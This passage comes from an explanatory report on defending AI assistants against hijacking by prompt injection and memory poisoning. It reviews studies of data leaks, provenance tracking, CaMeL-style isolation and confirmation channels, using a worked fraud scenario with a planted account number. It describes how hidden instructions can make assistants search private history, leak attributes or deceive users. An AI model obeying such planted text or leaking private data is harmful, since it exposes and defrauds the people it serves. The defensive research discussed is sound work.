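where $W$ is the set of people who will see the later conversation and $A$ is the set who were present at the earlier one. If Ruth tells the assistant about the tax return in private, $A$ contains only her, so the fact cannot enter a group conversation with Gordon. When the software cannot tell who is present, it assumes that anyone might be and admits only public facts.

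The system let no forbidden fact through in Liu's 79 invented scenarios. As Liu points out, this result follows from the rule, so it doesn't measure how well the system would withstand real attacks. The rule also blocks some harmless uses. If Ruth has told Gordon and her sister Anne about her epilepsy separately, the assistant cannot use that fact when she talks to both of them together, though neither would learn anything new.

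In Ruth's private chats, $W$ contains only Ruth, so the rule allows every fact, and a hijacker who wants to deceive her there can use her whole profile. The rule also allows a false fact that a stranger sent her, since she was part of that conversation. Liu acknowledges that the rule does not stop planted content from reaching the owner. In a conversation with Gordon, the rule would hide Ruth's private worries but not the payments they have discussed, which are what a fraudster would need to deceive him.

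### Releasing only the facts a task needs

*AirGapAgent*, from 2024, is an early attempt to give an agent only the user data that one task requires. Bagdasarian and colleagues simulated an agent that held a user's profile and dealt with an outside party, such as a restaurant taking a booking. A dishonest party could pretend that the situation had changed, for example by announcing an alien invasion and asking for the user's data to save Earth. With Google's Gemini Ultra as the agent, a single such message reduced the protected share of private data from 94 to 45 percent.

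Their remedy used two models. The first read the user's task and full profile before any contact with the outside party, and selected the appropriate facts. The second received only those facts and talked to the outside party. Under the same attack, this agent protected 97 percent of the private data, because the model that the attacker could talk to did not have most of it. The test was easy in some ways, since the profiles were tidy lists and each conversation had only one question and one answer. But selecting the facts before contact is still a good idea, because the attacker cannot influence what the first model selects.

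Most assistants instead give one model all the user's information and rely on its judgment. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured how good that judgment is with *CIMemories*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They invented ten people with an average of 147 attributes each, and asked models to write messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan. For each task, some attributes were necessary to include and others were inappropriate. The researchers ran every task five times and counted an attribute as violated if the model revealed it even once in a task where it was inappropriate. They also measured completeness, the share of necessary attributes that the messages included.

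| Model | Attributes violated (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 25.1 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1 | 57.6 |

GPT-4o revealed the least private information, partly because it shared less information overall. But a model can reveal less and still be useful. GPT-5 included nearly as many necessary facts as Qwen-3 with about a third of the violations. When models failed, they usually chose the relevant part of a person's life but not the right details from it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7 percent of the financial facts it needed, along with 14.3 percent of those it should not have received. In another case, a message to a landlord about lease terms mentioned that the state nursing board had suspended the tenant's licence.

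Violations added up with use. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1 percent of the attributes improperly after one task and 9.6 percent after 40, and the figure reached 25.1 percent when it ran each task five times. If every attribute had had the same 9.6 percent chance of leaking in each round, five rounds would have revealed

$$1 - (1 - 0.096)^5 \approx 0.40$$

or 40 percent. The lower actual figure means that some attributes leaked again and again while others rarely did. Even so, a company that tested its assistant once would have missed more than half of the leaks that five rounds brought out.

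The benchmark covers only clear cases. GPT-5 labeled facts as appropriate or not while role-playing people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels that all three shared. Testing GPT-5 against its own labels may also inflate its score. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may perform better.

But the 2026 audit suggests that the problem persists. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini prompts designed to make it email stored facts to an outside recipient. In 31.9 percent of cases, the email contained the targeted attribute, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and a miscarriage. The researchers assumed that an attacker could deliver such prompts by prompt injection, so the rate applies to an already hijacked assistant. The other four assistants did not send email on their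 own in these tests.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, take the choice of memories away from the main model. Software usually finds relevant memories by turning the request and each memory into a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculating how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

$$S = \frac{q \cdot v}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the request's vector and $v$ is the memory's, and a score of 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The weakness is that a memory can resemble a request in its wording even when the recipient shouldn't see it. MemGate, the researchers' small add-on, multiplies each number in the memory's vector by a factor between 0 and 1 before scoring. It calculates these factors from the request and the memory together. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with the request at (1, 0) and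 the memory at (0.8, 0.6), which gives a score of 0.8. If MemGate multiplies the memory's first number by 0.25 and leaves the second alone, the memory becomes (0.2, 0.6) and its score falls to about 0.32, so other memories will probably take its place.

MemGate learned its factors from 1,640 examples, each with one suitable and one unsuitable memory for the same request. The researchers added it to OpenClaw, the open-source agent from the memory-poisoning tests, running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. Replies that improperly drew on an unrelated part of the user's life fell from 27.0 to 3.5 percent. Failures to use a helpful memory also fell, from 14.3 to 6.7 percent. The typical memory search time rose from 1.47 to 1.59 seconds.

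This is the best combination of privacy and usefulness in any of these studies, but it has gaps. MemGate affects only how memories are ranked. The model still reads the full text of every memory selected, so if a sentence mentions both Thursday's appointment and the epilepsy, the model sees both. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested it with honest users and with users who wanted to misuse their own agent, but not with an outsider who had hijacked someone else's.

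Even if the selection were perfect and the assistant used only the facts a task needs, a hijacker would still have those facts. When Ruth asks how to pay the care home, the assistant needs the name of the home, the amount and the date, and a false bill would require the same details. The hijacker would not have access to her epilepsy or her fear of Gordon, so it would be harder to frighten her but not much harder to send her a convincing bill.

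### Asking first

An assistant could ask its user before it uses a sensitive fact. Current products come closest to this when they store facts rather than use them. If a Claude user allows sensitive topics in memory, Claude shows a notice each time it saves one. Jarin and colleagues propose going further by requiring a password or PIN to access the riskiest kinds of memory. *AirGapAgent* asks the user only when an outside party's request would change the task.

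For this to stop a hijacker, the question has to come from the software around the model, because a hijacked model could give a harmless reason for needing the fact or just not ask. The hijacker could also have hidden instructions take effect only when Ruth asks about the overdue fees, since she will naturally agree then to let the assistant use what it knows about them. Ordinary facts would need no permission, and Gordon's travel plans or his habit of replying "ok" would probably count as ordinary. Neither Jarin and colleagues nor Bagdasarian and colleagues measured how often people would refuse. Someone who sees such a question several times a day may soon say yes without reading it.

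### When the model can search for itself

All of these limits fail if the model can search the user's full history at any time. Suppose Ruth asks the model to move the meeting, and the software gives it only her free times. To find the meeting, the model reads the supplier's email, which contains a hidden instruction to look up her money worries. The model searches her history for "overdue" and "penalty", and the search tool returns passages from her late-night chats, so the context now contains everything the software held back. A relevance filter like MemGate on the search tool would not necessarily help, because the hijacker in effect wrote the query and the passages fit it very well.

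ChatGPT and Claude can both search a user's past chats, and Claude's search also covers chats about topics that Anthropic keeps out of Claude's memory. Paul's website had already shown that an outsider could get personal facts out of Claude.

Telling the model not to make such searches is weak protection, because a hijacked model follows someone else's instructions. In *CIMemories*, instructions to protect privacy made GPT-5 reveal fewer inappropriate facts, but also fewer necessary ones. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how, even without an attack, a model that developers have trained further to be helpful may start to volunteer private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

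The rule therefore has to be part of the software that fetches the data and cover every way of fetching it. Liu makes the same argument against filters that check only the finished reply, because the model has already received the fact by then. In Liu's system, the check applies to recent messages, summaries and a store of linked facts. When the model looks up something it may not see, it gets the same "not found" answer as when nothing exists, so it cannot detect that anything is being withheld. If a summary blends facts from several conversations, the software cannot trace each sentence to its source, so the system shows the summary only to the owner. ChatGPT's continually updated summary would presumably be just as hard to separate by source.

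Such software also has to identify the task without relying on a model that someone else may already control. *AirGapAgent* identifies it from the user's own request, before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote. If Ruth asks to move a meeting, the software would allow searches of her calendar and refuse searches of her chats until she asked for something else. But if the task turns out to need more data, such as an old email that explains why the meeting matters, the agent has to stop and wait for her.

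### Facts that no single record contains

A rule that checks facts one by one can miss what they reveal together. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 288 invented cases. In a typical case, one session gives the date of an appointment, another gives the code of a programme, and a third explains that the code stands for counselling at a particular clinic. It takes all three sessions to work out that the user is having counselling there on that date.

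They then gave an assistant an ordinary task that did not require the secret, such as writing a packing list, and told it not to volunteer private facts. In 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used, the assistant stated the whole secret in at least two of three attempts. The rate was 22.9 percent when it had the complete history in its context.

Those rates are for an assistant that is trying to be discreet. A hijacker would tell it to look for secrets, so the more relevant figure is how often all the pieces reached the model, which was 60 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the memory system. The assistant was Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, and a stronger one would probably be better at putting the pieces together.

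Harmless records can together reveal a sensitive fact, which weakens every limit that depends on labelling facts as sensitive. An assistant that never stores diagnoses may still store that Ruth sees Dr. Osei on the first Monday of each month, that she gave up driving in March, and that she asked whether flashing lights at a concert could be a problem. These records could together suggest epilepsy. Yang and colleagues found that removing the clues that connect such records can stop an assistant from stating the secret, even though every individual value remains visible. Keeping records apart may therefore help, as well as hiding the sensitive ones. But the designer has to guess which connections will matter, and a harmless record may become revealing only when a later one is added.

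### What the limits cost

People give assistants personal information because it makes the assistants more useful. In Anthropic's examples, a user who explains once how her team defines its metrics gets the right definitions in every later report, and a user who mentions a gluten allergy gets suitable recipes. An assistant that had to ask Ruth each time who Gordon is would save her little work.

The loss of usefulness depends heavily on how the limit works. The assistant that Yang and colleagues tested refused all or part of 53.1 percent of requests when it had no history, compared with 5.6 to 10.0 percent when it could retrieve a few memories. Other models rated its helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, at 0.94 with no history, 1.68 to 1.82 with a few memories, and 1.83 with the complete history. Retrieving at most five memories therefore preserved nearly all the usefulness of the full record,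 while revealing the secret in far fewer cases.

A crude filter can lose most of that benefit. When Hannoon and colleagues admitted only memories whose similarity to the request was above 0.5, improper use of unrelated memories fell from 56.2 to 24.4 percent, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3 to 71.3 percent. MemGate caused no such overall loss, though it did worse on some tasks. On LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations, OpenClaw's overall score rose from 38.9 to 40.8 with MemGate, but its score on the open-domain questions fell from 22.8 to 16.9.

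A more basic objection is that deception may need very few facts. In the Indiana experiment, a friend's name was enough to get passwords from most of the students. Ruth's assistant can't write to Gordon for her without learning that she works with him. Strict limits may therefore make the assistant much less useful and still leave a hijacker with enough facts to deceive her.

The objection is stronger for frauds that rely on a plausible request than for those that rely on pressure. An assistant seldom needs Ruth's worries for a task, so it could forget them, or keep them where only she can open them, without much inconvenience to her. But it needs invoices and payment dates for its ordinary work. Hiding old invoices would leave a hijacker with less material for a forgery, but it would also prevent an honest assistant from using them to catch a false account number.

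## Restricting what a hijacked assistant can show and do

One reason to secure Ruth Halloran's assistant rather than restrict its access to her information is that her old invoices might help catch a false account number. Another is that the expected loss is proportional to the chance that an outsider gains control of the assistant, so a defence that prevents nine hijackings in ten cuts the loss by 90 percent on all three views (profile, channel and theft). Removing the profile hardly reduces the loss on the channel view.

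The drawback is that an outsider who gets past the defences can reach everything the assistant has kept. How much it can safely keep therefore depends on how well the defences work and whether they protect against deception as well as theft.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Makers first tried to train models to ignore instructions in the content they read, or to filter such content out. These defences make attacks fail more often, but an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on programming tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99 percent, so the model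 evidently resisted some attacks however often the attacker repeated them. Researchers have also broken twelve published defences of this kind by designing attacks for each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests had mostly found success rates near zero.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind (2025), restricts what an attack can do without relying on a model to recognize it. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to pay the care home's latest invoice. A planning model uses only her request to write a short program that finds the latest email from the care home, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in the two values. Because the planning model never sees the email, a hidden instruction to forward Ruth's tax documents cannot add a step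 to the program.

The email can still supply a false account number, because the program needs that number. CaMeL therefore attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it, and checks these records against fixed rules before each action. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check some rules earlier, on the finished program, before any of it runs. One of their rules is

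$$\mathbf{AG}\,\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

where **AG** means "at every point on every path through the program" and a tainted value is one that comes from an untrusted source. In words, the program may never send money if the recipient or the amount comes from such a source.

This rule would protect Ruth from the false invoice, but it would also block the genuine one, since both arrive by email. The software could take the account number from a list of payees she had set up herself, though the amount would still come from the email. Otherwise it would have to ask Ruth, whom the outsider can deceive. Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks like this, in which a stranger's text has to lead to a real action, as the deepest open problem in the field.

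In standard tests, these designs stop nearly all attempts to make an agent do something its user did not request. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of office and banking tasks, none of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and its models read and wrote nearly three times as much text.

The protection can fail when several agents work together. If one agent puts a stranger's text into its request to another, the second agent treats that text as its user's instruction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by sending instructions and outside data between agents separately. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when CaMeL protected each agent on its own, and never with the fix. The loss of usefulness was modest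 for the strongest models and larger for weaker ones.

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen is harder to protect this way, because the planning model has to write its program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches in advance for the different screens that might appear. Their agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models, and a misleading screen could still make it take the wrong branch. An assistant that works through well-defined mail and calendar tools loses much less performance.

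Nobody has yet attacked CaMeL as persistently as researchers attacked the twelve earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools for agents, began similar testing on Progent, a system that checks each action against rules about which tools an agent may use. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack designed to get past it succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. But the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent. They tested one small model and one attack design, so a determined attacker might succeed more often, and the drop in completed tasks might be smaller with a stronger model.

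### Recording where a memory came from

CaMeL tracks sources during one task, but a memory outlasts the task. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the source gets lost. When an assistant condenses what it has read, "an email said that the care home has a new billing contact" can become "the care home has a new billing contact". The new sentence contains nothing suspicious and looks like something Ruth told the assistant. In tests based on AgentDojo, small open models presented outside content as the user's own history, or as something with similar authority, in at least 95.8 percent of the memories they wrote.

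Inspecting the text of a memory is therefore a weak check. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that a poisoned memory causes no harm until the assistant uses it, so there may be nothing to detect when the assistant saves it.

Xu and colleagues have the surrounding software, which the model cannot overrule, record the source of each memory. The levels of authority run from unknown sources, through outside content and the user's own history, up to facts the user has explicitly confirmed. A claim $q$ in a memory gets no more authority than the weakest source $o_i$ that supports it:

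$$\text{authority}(q) \le \min_i \, \text{authority}(o_i)$$

Suppose a memory combines a stranger's email about a new account with Ruth's own remark that she pays the care home every month. The assistant should still treat the claim about the account as outside content. It may use the claim when looking something up, but it needs a fact that Ruth has confirmed before it makes a payment, changes a password or sends a message.

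Without this protection, attacks succeeded in up to 93.3 percent of invented cases using memories written by one of the models. In cases based on recorded agent sessions, a filter that inspected the text still let through 51.8 percent of attacks. With the rule, no unauthorized high-risk action got through, and actions the user had confirmed still worked. The rule blocks unauthorized high-risk actions largely by design, provided that the software labels every source and risk correctly. It does not protect users who are tricked into confirming an action.

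A record of sources also helps after an attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that storing each memory's source, version and time makes it possible to audit memories and restore an earlier state. If Ruth learned on Friday that Monday's supplier email was hostile, the software could remove Monday's false memory and keep the rest. It would also need a record of which later memories the false one influenced. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) keeps such a record for every entry and protects it with cryptographic signatures. No attack succeeded in its three sets of tests, and each check took less than a thousandth of a second. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* objects that this design never lets legitimate outside information support a sensitive action. For Ruth, that would include a real change of account at the care home.

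Piet and colleagues measured how much simpler limits reduce an assistant's usefulness. They retuned their attack against each defence, let 100 harmless sessions pass, and separately tested the assistant on seven kinds of ordinary task. The table shows their results, in percent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro with two types of memory.

| Defence | Archive of old chats: attacks succeeding | Tasks completed | Distilled facts: attacks succeeding | Tasks completed |
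|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 99 | 80 | 94 |
| Remember only what the user wrote | 5 | 89 | 10 | 76 |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 5 | 71 | 5 | 66 |
| Cut each memory to 80 characters | 30 | 89 | 20 | 79 |
| Block sending after contact with outside content | 0 | 71 | 0 | 65 |

With 20 test cases, a rate of 5 percent is a single success, so the small differences mean little. The averages also don't show which useful tasks each limit prevents. An assistant that remembers only the user's words forgets the study plan it drew up for Ruth last week. One that can't send after it has read the inbox can never answer an email by itself, which is much of what Ruth wants it for. Limiting memory to what the user wrote seems the best tradeoff for many people, though it would not help if Ruth pasted a hostile letter into the chat herself.

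A maker can also instruct the model not to form memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues automatically improved such instructions and tested them on memories meant to change what the assistant says. With the instructions, GPT-5.5 stored 1.2 percent of these memories, down from 99.8 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none. After the researchers redesigned the attack with the defence in mind, GPT-5.5 stored 15.2 percent and Kimi K2.6 stored 64.6 percent, while Claude and Gemini still stored none. The models still saved memories when users asked them to. The instructions have almost no downside, so makers have little reason to leave them out, but how well they work depends heavily on the model.

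Torres and colleagues added a second model that scores each candidate memory on seven points, including how far to trust the source, whether the text contains orders, and whether it contradicts existing memories. Another check examines memories when the assistant retrieves them. Together, the checks reduced the success rate of the whole attack from about 60 percent to below 12 percent on average with three of the four models, and to 20 percent with the weakest. In the one memory system they report in detail, the checks usually lowered answer scores by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence.

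Users can do some of this checking themselves. Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognize. But the audit by Jarin and colleagues found that a memory page can leave out much of what the assistant has kept.

### Links, files and requests for secrets

If an outsider gains control of the assistant anyway, the software that displays its replies can still keep some of them from doing harm. In Radware's demonstration, the hijacked assistant generated a web page to match the user's shopping request. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) describes a flaw, found by the security firm Permiso, that let links, fake warnings and QR codes hidden in a web page appear inside ChatGPT's summary of that page. In both cases the danger came from active content in the reply, which the display software can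 refuse to show.

The program can show each link's full destination and make only some addresses clickable, such as those the user typed herself. It can also block images from other sites, since the site's owner can see from an image loading that someone has read the reply. Files are safer if they open in a viewer that runs no code, submits no forms and has no connection to the internet. Such a viewer would have stopped the file in Radware's other demonstration from sending out the user's details.

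Login pages and requests for secrets need a stricter limit. An assistant doesn't need to collect a password in a chat or on a page it has written, because the user can sign in through her browser, where a password manager fills in the password only on the site it belongs to. A stored payment method can replace a typed card number. Makers could then tell users that the assistant never asks for passwords or card numbers, a rule Ruth would find easier to remember than a list of the warning signs of fraud.

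These limits make an assistant less useful to programmers who want working web pages and shoppers who want links. Software that already tracks sources could apply the strict limits only to replies that draw on outside content, but for someone who mostly asks about her mail, that would be nearly every reply. Neither Radware nor eWeek reports how many people such limits would protect.

Output limits of this kind don't stop an ordinary sentence that contains a false account number. At most, the display could add a note that the number first appeared on Tuesday, in an email from an address that had never written to Ruth before, and that it differs from the one on four earlier invoices. The software would have to generate this note from its own records, because a hijacked model could write a falsely reassuring one. The idea is untested, although GPT-5.4 became far less useful to an attacker when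 it had to tell the user what it had saved.

### Confirming payments through a separate channel

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login does not show which actions the user has authorized. The bank or Gordon Pell can tell that a payment request came from Ruth's account, but not whether she wanted the payment.

Confirmation helps if it happens over a channel the assistant can't read or write to. Gordon's habit of replying "ok" to an email doesn't help, because a hijacked assistant with access to Ruth's mail can write the request and read the answer. A phone call between the two of them does, and so does a call from Ruth to the care home, as long as she takes the number from her paper contract. If she asks the assistant for the number, the outsider can choose who answers.

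A separate channel also needs to supply information that the deceived person lacks. Suppose Ruth's banking app asks her to confirm a transfer of 3,000 dollars to a certain account. She taps yes because her assistant has told her that the account belongs to the care home. The app would protect her much better if it also showed the account holder's name, because a fraudster's account is unlikely to be in the care home's name. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before euro transfers.

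Too many confirmations make people careless, a problem that Narisetty and colleagues call approval fatigue. Suppose the roofing firm makes 60 payments a month, two of them to a new or changed account. Asking about every payment would mean 60 questions, most with an obvious answer. Asking only about the two would take Ruth and Gordon a few minutes and still cover any fraud that redirects money to a new account. Other unusual requests, such as sending payroll records to a new address, could go through the same channel.

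This is probably the cheapest protection against the frauds that matter most to a small firm, and it works regardless of how the outsider got in or what he knows. It doesn't protect decisions that never look unusual. If a hijacked assistant steers Ruth toward an expensive but genuine lender, for example, a call to that lender will confirm everything is in order.

### An assistant that only talks

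Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning about private data, untrusted content and outside communication into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not run on its own. A person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. A designer could stop the theft by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by denying it private data, or by letting it send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

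Meta's description of its rule implies that an ordinary reply to the user, even a false one, does not count as communicating externally. Its examples of this third property are sending email, making reservations and filling in web forms. In a passage on the rule's limits, Meta lists "misinformation in the agent's response" among the lower-consequence results of prompt injection, and says that following the rule is not sufficient protection against these.

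Suppose Ruth's assistant can read her mail and files but cannot send, pay or open web addresses. It has properties A and B, so it satisfies the rule without anyone's approval. A stranger emails her claiming that the care home has changed banks. When she asks how to pay the overdue fees, the assistant gives her the correct amount and months but the wrong account number. She types the number into her banking app and loses 3,000 dollars. The rule worked as intended, because nothing left the assistant, but "lower consequence" is a poor description of this case, since she lost as much as she would have if the assistant had made the payment itself.

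Counting replies as outside actions would not fix the rule. Every answer that drew on both private data and a stranger's email would then need a person's approval. Ruth would have to give that approval, but she asked the assistant because she didn't know the account number. The name on the account or a call to the care home would give her the independent source she needs.

Memory creates a second difficulty. Meta allows an agent that needs all three properties to start a new session with a fresh context, but if the assistant then loads a memory that came from a hostile email, the new session contains untrusted content too. The strictest defence that Piet and colleagues tested labels such memories and blocks outgoing mail in any session that retrieves one, but it still lets the assistant talk to the user.

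Most of the technical defences share this gap. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent misleading text, and Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more of what AI writes. The promotional memories that 31 companies tried to plant in assistants would also influence users only through what the assistant says.

### Legal duties

If Ruth lived in Dublin instead of Ottawa, the EU's AI Act would cover her assistant. Article 5 prohibits putting on the market or using an AI system that employs purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The article also prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic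 situation, though being two months behind on a bill may not count as such a vulnerability.

A hijacked assistant that talks Ruth into paying a fraudster fits much of the first description. But the Act mainly binds providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. The hijacker did not build Ruth's assistant and has no authority over it, so he fits neither role well. Even if a court read "using" broadly enough to include him, a regulator can't fine someone it can't identify. Laws against fraud and computer intrusion already forbid what he does, but they can't be enforced against him either unless he is identified.

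The Act might apply to the maker instead, because Article 5 covers harmful effects as well as intentions. Its recitals, which explain the articles, add that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the cause was outside the provider's control and not reasonably foreseeable. Makers foresee prompt injection and often write about it, so a company that left out well-known protections would have trouble using that excuse. Still, the article targets manipulative systems, and this argument would stretch it to cover badly defended ones. The Act requires only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, and a general personal assistant normally isn't classed as high-risk.

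Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Ruth already knows, and labels of this kind did little in trials. She doesn't know whom the AI is working for, and the article does not address that. It also does little for Gordon. The Act requires a visible notice on AI-written text only when someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, so a private email about an invoice doesn't need one.

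In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog go further and propose that companies owe a duty of loyalty to the people who trust them with their data. The duty would bar a company from using that data, or designing its products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Lawyers and trustees have a similar duty to the people they serve. The idea is appealing for assistants because Ruth confides in hers much as she would in an adviser. It would forbid the assistant's maker to steer her toward a lender that pays it commission, even if everything the assistant told her were true.

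In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a closely related proposal. They argued that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a company that earns money by influencing its users cannot be loyal to both groups. Regulators might then settle for a weak duty to users and leave the business model alone. The objection is weaker for an assistant funded by subscriptions than for one funded by advertising.

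Hijacking raises a different difficulty, because a maker can be entirely loyal to Ruth and still lose control of her assistant through a lack of care. A duty of loyalty would help her mainly where the company had weakened her protection for its own benefit, for example by letting the assistant save memories from strangers' emails because a fuller memory keeps customers. The duty would help Gordon less, because he is not the assistant's user and the maker has promised him nothing.
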